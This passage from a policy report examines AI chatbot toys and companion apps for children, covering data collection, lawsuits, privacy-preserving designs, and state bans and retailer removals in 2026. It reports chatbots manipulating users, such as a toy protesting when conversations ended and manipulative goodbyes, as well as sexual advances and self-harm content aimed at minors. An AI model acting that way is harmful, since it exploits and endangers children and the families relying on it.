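Miko 3 also improved. Giella reports that in 2026 PIRG found it less likely than before to protest when researchers ended a conversation. Miko claims, based on internal tests, that the robot also outperforms leading general-purpose models on child safety. If Miko's income had depended heavily on the robot pleading with users to keep talking, the company would have had a reason to resist the change. It may instead have judged that bad reviews would lose it more money than shorter conversations would.

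### Character.AI's under-18s and the lawsuits

Character.AI's decision in 2025 to bar under-18s from open-ended chat seems at first to contradict the claim that the pursuit of data makes these products less safe. Under-18s held about a tenth of its American accounts, going by the ages users declared. The company gave up the time they spent in those chats and any new data the chats would have produced.

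But the decision came about a year after the mother of Sewell Setzer III, who died by suicide at 14, sued the company. She accused Character.AI of sexually and emotionally abusing him through its chatbots. More families then sued, and by the time the restriction took effect, the FTC had also ordered the company to answer questions about its effects on children. Character.AI's decision shows that a company can protect minors even when doing so reduces use and the data it collects, but it made that decision once the legal risk had become severe. Its earlier conduct may still support the claim that the pursuit of data makes products less safe.

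Before the restriction, Character.AI said its platform was safe for users aged 13 and over, but Futurism's investigations found characters open to minors that were devoted to suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. The company could not claim to be unaware that minors used the platform, since many users had declared an age under 18. Users had made many of the characters, and the founders had spoken about letting people decide what the service was for. Checking all those characters would have cost money and driven some users away. A wish for growth could therefore explain the weak moderation, but so could the founders' beliefs or neglect.

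Some users complained on Reddit that the chatbots made unwanted sexual advances in conversations that had nothing to do with sex. A company that cared only about pleasing its users would have fixed this.

Lawsuits can provide better evidence of a company's motives than any toy test, because courts can make companies hand over emails and the results of internal experiments. Character.AI settled the families' cases in 2026 for undisclosed sums, so its executives will not have to explain their decisions at trial in those cases.

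Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, died by suicide in April 2025 after discussing it with ChatGPT. In one of the most direct allegations, his parents alleged in an amended complaint that October that OpenAI had relaxed its rules on conversations about self-harm to keep people using the chatbot. OpenAI denies responsibility for the death. Even if the allegation is true, it does not show that OpenAI relaxed the rules to collect more data. Similarly, Meta's guidelines describe what the company allowed but do not establish that it did so for the sake of engagement or data.

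### Protections that need children's data

Some of the best protections require a company to analyse more of what children say and to keep some of it. Software has to examine a child's words to detect a mention of self-harm, and parents can read an exchange only if the company has kept it.

Collecting a family's private data does not guarantee protection, because a parent could still miss a warning. Bondu flagged one self-harm exchange for parents but missed the next. Common Sense Media also found that "real-time" alerts arrived late and that the transcripts shown to parents left out words without explanation.

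The hardest question is how much conversation history a company needs. Yu and colleagues interviewed 26 parents and developmental psychology experts, including five in a pilot, and showed them excerpts from the Character.AI conversations that young users had donated. Parents tended to judge a conversation high-risk as soon as suicide or flirtation came up, while the experts looked for patterns over time, such as repeated references to self-harm or a growing dependence on the character.

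Parents and experts also disagreed about who should be told about risky conversations. Parents wanted notifications and summaries when a conversation involved sex, drugs, bullying or disturbing characters. The experts preferred to involve other people only in a crisis and otherwise to build protections for the young person into the chatbot, such as prompts to reflect or gentle redirection.

Both approaches have drawbacks for a teenager's privacy. Software could flag a single mention of suicide and then delete the rest of the chat, but parents would receive many alerts, some about things the teenager had good reason to keep private. Parents would learn much less under the experts' approach, but the company would need to keep earlier conversations in some form to recognise a pattern.

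Monitoring can also make teenagers less safe if they try to avoid it. Yu and colleagues cite research in which 76% of children's reviews of parental-control apps gave one star. Children who dislike the apps are probably more likely to review them, so the figure overstates how common the dislike is. Still, a 15-year-old who expects a chatbot to report every mention of sadness may switch to one that reports nothing, or stop mentioning sadness.

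Age checks also require some data, because a company has to learn which users need a child's protections. Kumma had no age setting in 2025, while PIRG's researchers set Grok and Miko 3 to age five and got better protections. But knowing a user's age is not enough by itself, since Bondu explained the cannabis slang "420" to a six-year-old's account.

A company may keep children's conversations to run a safety feature, so keeping them does not necessarily mean it is putting profit before safety. The practice becomes suspicious when the company keeps far more than the feature uses, or lets its advertising and training teams use the same records. Amazon's storage of children's Alexa recordings is the best evidence that a commercial use of data can lead a company to hold it for too long. The danger there was that the recordings could leak or be misused. Nobody has shown that keeping them made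 Alexa's replies less suitable for children.

### How to find out whether money is the cause

Researchers have shown that some guardrails weaken in long chats, that manipulative goodbyes from chatbots can keep adults talking and that toy companies sometimes expose the records they keep. The law also gives companies that run general chatbots a reason not to learn which users are under 13. It is plausible, but unproven, that companies have weakened children's guardrails or avoided age checks to get more conversation. The narrower claim that they did so for the data, and not just to sell subscriptions or grow, has the least support.

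Researchers could test the link with advertising on ChatGPT, because only its cheaper plans carry advertisements. They could run identical conversations on plans with and without advertisements, using the same model, and compare how readily ChatGPT accepts a goodbye or suggests a break. This would also test OpenAI's promise that advertisements do not influence the replies. A difference would be strong evidence that the source of income matters. Finding no difference would weaken the advertising explanation for ChatGPT, though OpenAI might still design every plan to encourage long sessions.

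Researchers could study whether toys' replies change when their makers change how they earn money. Curio, for example, announced in 2025 that it planned to introduce a subscription. Researchers could try the same questions and goodbyes on its toys many times before and after such a change, then have people rate the replies without knowing which version they came from. They would also need to test other makers' toys over the same period, because a new language model could change the replies without any change in the business.

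Neither test would distinguish a wish for data from a wish for longer sessions. Distinguishing them would probably require a company's own records of a safer design that it tried and rejected. If a company noted in a memo that a time limit had cut the number of transcripts available for training, and then dropped the limit, the data motive would be hard to deny. The FTC may be able to find such records at the seven chatbot companies it questioned in 2025, but none of them makes toys.

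## Ways to limit what is collected

A company can't sell, leak or train on records of children's conversations if those records don't exist. Engineers can design toys that never create some of them. Legislators and shops can keep certain toys off the market, or forbid certain uses of the data, without relying on parents to judge privacy policies.

### Keeping the child's voice at home

A push-to-talk button lets a toy record only while someone is holding the button down. Hello Barbie had one in its belt buckle and FoloToy's Kumma had one in its paw. The button works best if it physically connects the microphone, as it did in Hello Barbie, because then a software fault can't start a recording. But a three-year-old has to keep squeezing the paw while working out what to say, and may let go in the middle of a sentence. The button also doesn't protect anyone else who speaks while a child is holding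 it. The doll in the Hello Barbie lawsuit recorded a party guest even though it had a push-to-talk button.

Speech recognition inside the toy would keep the child's voice at home and send out only text. Whisper, a speech recogniser that OpenAI released for anyone to download in 2022, can run on a laptop or a recent phone without an internet connection. It makes more mistakes with children than with adults, but retraining it on children's speech helps. Kid-Whisper, a version retrained on recordings of American pupils talking with a virtual science tutor, got about 9 words in 100 wrong on similar recordings, compared with about 14 for the original model of the same size. Those pupils were roughly 8 to 11 years old, and a four-year-old shouting over a television would be much harder to transcribe.

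That version of Whisper has 244 million weights, so at one byte each it needs about 244 megabytes of memory, more than the cheapest toy chips have. A maker could instead send the sound by Bluetooth to a parent's phone and run the recogniser there, but the toy would work only near the phone, and the maker would have to secure the Bluetooth link. My Friend Cayla also relied on a phone, although its app sent the sound to a server.

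A few Amazon Echo models in the United States could once convert speech to text on the device and send only the text to Amazon. Amazon withdrew the option in March 2025, saying that Alexa's new AI features relied on the processing power of its cloud.

Speech recognition on the device protects only the audio, even when it works perfectly. A transcript of a child saying "Nobody played with me today" is just as private as the recording, and it is easier to search.

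### A bear that never goes online

To keep the text at home too, the maker has to put the language model in the toy or on the parent's phone. A model that only tells stories can be very small. In 2023, Microsoft researchers trained models on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories using words that a three- or four-year-old usually knows. Models with fewer than 10 million weights, or about 10 megabytes, could write fluent, consistent stories several paragraphs long.

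Such a model could tell Ada her dragon story, but it couldn't talk with her about why nobody had played with her. Models that can hold a simple conversation on a phone have around a billion weights. They need about 500 megabytes even with each weight compressed to half a byte, and they still make more mistakes than the large models that toy makers use over the internet.

In the invented example of Ada's five-minute chat, a bear that processed everything locally would keep all 50 recordings, transcripts, prompts and replies in the house. If the maker moved only the speech software into the bear, the 20 sound files would stay in the house, but the 30 text files would still go to companies' servers.

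An offline toy is harder to fix. FoloToy improved Kumma within about a month, presumably by doing much of the work on its servers. If the model had been inside the bear, each family would have had to install an update, and some would not have bothered. But a company couldn't change how an offline bear behaves without families knowing. Any memories would be stored in the bear, so parents would need to erase them before giving it away.

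### Keeping less on the server

Most makers will probably keep using large models over the internet, but they can store much less data. Curio says it already deletes audio promptly after transcribing it. This limits how many children's voices a thief could copy and has little downside for the child, though parents can't listen to old recordings and engineers can't check what the software misheard. Transcripts and suppliers' copies remain after the audio is deleted.

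Companies could avoid building up transcripts by keeping conversations only briefly. Miko 3 remembers details for only a few prompts, which shows that a company can sell a toy with a short memory. To protect the child, though, the company would also have to delete each conversation from its servers soon after it ended and require its suppliers to do the same. The child would then have to repeat details such as her brother's name every day, and parents could no longer read what the toy had said.

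Third-party trackers are the easiest to remove, because a toy can talk without them. Three of the ten companion apps that Cybernews examined had none. A maker that removes them has to build its own crash reporting or learn about faults more slowly. Removing them also doesn't stop the maker from logging everything itself.

Safety monitoring is more difficult because software has to examine a child's words to notice a danger, but it doesn't have to keep them. A filter could record "possible loneliness, Tuesday" and discard Ada's sentence. A series of dated flags might still reveal the kind of pattern that experts told Yu and colleagues they looked for. Meta's tool similarly shows parents topics rather than full conversations, but that doesn't mean Meta deletes the chats.

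If every exchange is deleted at once, nobody can check a flag afterwards. Suppose a child makes 200 remarks a day and the filter wrongly flags one in a thousand. Her parents would get about six false alarms a month and couldn't tell them from real ones. A compromise would be to keep the flagged exchange for a few days and delete everything else immediately. The flags would need a deletion date too, since a list of a child's lonely days is sensitive even without her words. Character.AI's risk scores show how such a list can end up among a bankrupt company's assets.

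### California's pause on chatbot toys

California chose to ban the sale of these toys temporarily instead of regulating their data. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 867 on 10 September 2026. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026), forbids anyone to make, sell or exchange a toy that includes a companion chatbot, to hold one with intent to sell it, or to offer one to a retailer. Families can keep the toys they own.

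The law specifies no start date, so under the state's usual rule it takes effect on 1 January 2027, the date Giella also reports. It expires on 1 January 2031. According to a California State Senate press release, the pause gives lawmakers time to modernise the rules before these products reach children.

The law defines a toy as a physical product designed, marketed or manufactured for under-16s to play with. Earlier versions, shown in CalMatters' *SB 867* (2026), set the limit at 18, and one of them covered only products that the manufacturer had "designed or intended" for children. Adding "marketed" is useful because it should cover sellers who advertise a toy for three-year-olds but label it for older teenagers.

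A companion chatbot, under the law, is an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses in ordinary language and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship across multiple interactions. There are three exceptions:

- bots used only for purposes such as customer service, research or technical help
- video game characters that can discuss only the game
- stand-alone voice assistants that don't sustain a relationship or produce replies likely to stir the user's emotions

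The ban clearly covers Ada's bear, because it acts like a friend and remembers her. It probably doesn't cover an ordinary smart speaker with a children's mode, at least while the speaker only plays songs and answers questions. A bear that forgot each conversation might also fall outside the ban, since its maker could argue that it sustains no relationship. The law may therefore lead some makers to give their toys shorter memories.

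But the law makes no exception for toys that work offline or store nothing. It also has no rules on data, so a toy sold in December 2026 can go on recording in 2027. According to a California State Assembly analysis of an earlier version, people can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

New York followed on 24 November with a five-year ban on making, distributing and selling chatbot toys for children aged 12 and under. Giella reports that the ban will start on 22 February 2027, which, like the start of California's law, falls after the Christmas shopping season. Penalties run up to $15,000 a day for each violation, according to *Hochul signs five-year ban on AI chatbot toys in New York* (2026). The article describes narrower coverage than California's, with the ban applying to toys that have built-in, internet-connected chatbots. If so, a toy whose chatbot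 runs offline could be legal in New York and illegal in California.

### State limits on the use of chats

These bans do not cover chatbots on phones and computers, which many more minors use. *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) reports that 11 states had passed chatbot laws by June 2026, but these laws do not necessarily restrict what companies do with the chats. California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, requires operators to tell minors they are talking to an AI, remind them to take breaks and take steps to prevent sexually explicit content, none of which limits advertising or training.

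Legislators have proposed stronger limits. Future of Privacy Forum's *Common Chatbot Provisions* (2026) describes bills that would ban companies from selling chat logs or using people's messages for advertising, and a smaller number that would restrict training on minors' data, such as those in Tennessee, Virginia and Vermont. None of these three states was among the 11 that had passed chatbot laws by June.

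California's second chatbot law restricts one kind of profiling. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that from 1 July 2027, operators that allow children on their chatbots will have to turn off persistent memory by default. A default is weaker than a ban because someone can change it, and a company can turn off memory and still keep the transcripts. Even so, a chatbot has less to build a profile from if it doesn't remember what a teenager confided in earlier conversations.

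Adam's Law also makes it harder for a company to profit from not knowing users' ages. An operator must either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors. Phones will send apps a signal with the user's age bracket, and one bracket is under 13. Eichen and Leong note that a developer that receives the signal counts as having actual knowledge of the user's age range. The rule is state law, but the FTC takes a similar view of signals that mark a user as a child, so the developer would probably also find it hard to deny its COPPA duties.

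Laws already in force in Maryland and Utah could limit how some chatbot companies use children's data. Since October 2025, Maryland's general privacy law has forbidden companies to sell a person's data, or use it for targeted advertising, if they knew or should have known that the person was under 18. But its definition of targeted advertising excludes advertisements based on what someone does in the company's own apps, so it may not stop a chatbot company from using its own chats to target advertisements. Since May 2025, Utah has barred makers of mental-health chatbots from using what people type to choose advertisements for other products. That law protects users of all ages but doesn't cover other kinds of chatbots.

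### Amazon and eBay withdraw the toys

Shops acted before either state ban started. On 23 November 2026, more than 155 groups and experts wrote to the heads of Amazon and eBay. The signatories included Fairplay, the child-development organisation Zero to Three and the developmental paediatrician Jenny Radesky. According to Verghese (2026), in *Amazon, eBay AI Toy Sales Must Stop*, they made four demands:

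- suspend all listings of generative AI toys marketed to under-16s or likely to be used by them
- keep the toys off sale until independent tests show they are safe, including for privacy
- stop listings that present chatbots to children as friends or trackers of "emotional growth", and correct contradictory age labels
- warn existing customers and offer them refunds

Amazon at first removed the products named in the letter while it reviewed the claims. Bot Mutiny's *Child Safety Groups Urge Amazon, eBay to Stop AI Toys* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's report, shows why removing single listings doesn't work well. The plush bunny that had given sexual replies to the campaign group Alliance 4 Children was back on sale under a different seller after 48 hours, according to the group, and Amazon had to remove it again.

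By 2 December, Amazon was "far along" in removing most toys with AI chatbots, according to a Fairplay statement quoted in *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of “Chucky”-Like Incidents* (Tangermann, 2026). The brands included Miko, Curio, Ropet, GoLabs, Alilo and Contixo. Fairplay said the removals had missed a few toys. The removals covered only the United States and Canada (Verghese, 2026, *Breaking News*), so they did not help families shopping on Amazon's British site.

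On 4 December, eBay went further and banned the toys worldwide. Its new policy covers toys "designed or advertised for children that connect to a companion AI chatbot" (Faisal, 2026, *eBay Bans AI Chatbot Toys for Children Worldwide*). As in New York, the word "connect" may allow toys that work offline. Walmart told Newsweek that it blocks AI or internet-connected toys that don't meet its certification requirements.

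Amazon's new approval process could limit data collection more precisely than a ban. It requires brands to meet "additional safety and privacy requirements", and Amazon could use these to insist on push-to-talk or to refuse apps with trackers. But Rachel Franz of Fairplay complains that it is unclear how Amazon will approve toys. (Amazon, which paid $25 million over its own storage of children's recordings, is also an odd choice of privacy inspector.)

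Refunds might persuade some families to return their toys, but none of the four demands is for the makers to delete conversations they have already recorded.

### The case for controls over bans

Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* (2026) objects that the law bans these toys whatever safety measures their makers take. This is a serious problem for data protection in particular, because California treats a company that spends money on a private, offline bear the same as one that stores every word a child says. The law therefore gives companies little reason to build the more private toy before 2031. An exemption for toys that send and store no data would have fixed this, although those toys could still give children bad advice.

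Business groups opposed the pauses too. A California Legislature analysis lists the California Retailers Association and the Civil Justice Association of California against the bill. The Toy Association, which represents the American toy industry, opposes moratoriums and favors studying the toys instead, according to The Dispute Index's *AI chatbot toy ban* (2026). A study would be useful, but children would keep supplying recordings if the toys stayed on sale during it.

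The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, makes the fullest case for a lighter approach. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) argues that legislators are copying age checks, content restrictions and bans from social media, where these measures cut children off from benefits without addressing specific risks. Nearly 100 state chatbot bills had been introduced by August 2026, and she also fears that differing state rules would burden companies and still fail to protect children.

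Ambrose proposes that parents turn on a "child flag" when they set up a device. Apps and websites with age-restricted content would have to check for the flag and block the child from that content. She would also add parental controls for time, privacy and content, and require companies to disclose paid content. She opposes checking all users' ages, banning chatbots for all minors and banning targeted advertising.

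Her argument is strongest on age checks. A face scan or identity document creates a new sensitive record, for adults as well as children, whereas a flag only has to reveal that the user is a minor. But the flag is voluntary, so a child whose parents never set it looks like an adult. Companies also couldn't use it to determine whether a child is under 13 unless it included age brackets, as California's signal does.

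Parental controls do less to limit data collection because, like consent, they work well only for features that parents can see. Disclosure is also limited. A label can tell a 14-year-old that the boots on her screen are an advertisement, but the company has already used her conversation to choose them. A ban on targeted advertising would prevent that use, but it might also reduce income from free chatbots, which would affect families who can't pay for a subscription most.

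### Which step each measure closes

| Measure | Step it closes | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Push-to-talk | Recording by accident | Everything said while someone holds the button |
| Speech recognition in the toy or phone | Sending the voice to a server | The text of the conversation |
| Local language model | Sending the text to a model provider | Whatever the toy or parent's app stores |
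| Immediate deletion of audio | Storing the voice | Transcripts and suppliers' copies |
| Short-lived memory, with deletion on the server | Storing transcripts and notes | Copies that suppliers keep |
| No third-party trackers | Sending app data to outside companies | The maker's own logs |
| Safety flags without transcripts | Storing words for safety | The flags themselves |
| California and New York bans | Selling new toys, and so every later step | Toys already at home; chatbots on screens |
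| Adam's Law | Long-term memory, by default | Transcripts, and memory that someone turns on |
| Amazon's and eBay's removals | Sales through those sites, in the places covered | Other shops and toys already sold |
| ITIF's child flag and parental controls | Whatever parents choose to turn off | Uses that parents can't see |
| Ban on sale, advertising and model training | Reusing the conversation for profit | Recording, storage and theft |

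Few of these measures deal with the copy of a child's prompts that goes to the model provider. Running the model locally avoids sending that copy, and a ban on reuse limits what the provider can do with it. For a toy that stays online, the maker's contract with the provider matters most, because the maker can refuse to buy from a provider that keeps children's prompts. Parents never see that contract, but Amazon could ask for it before approving the toy.
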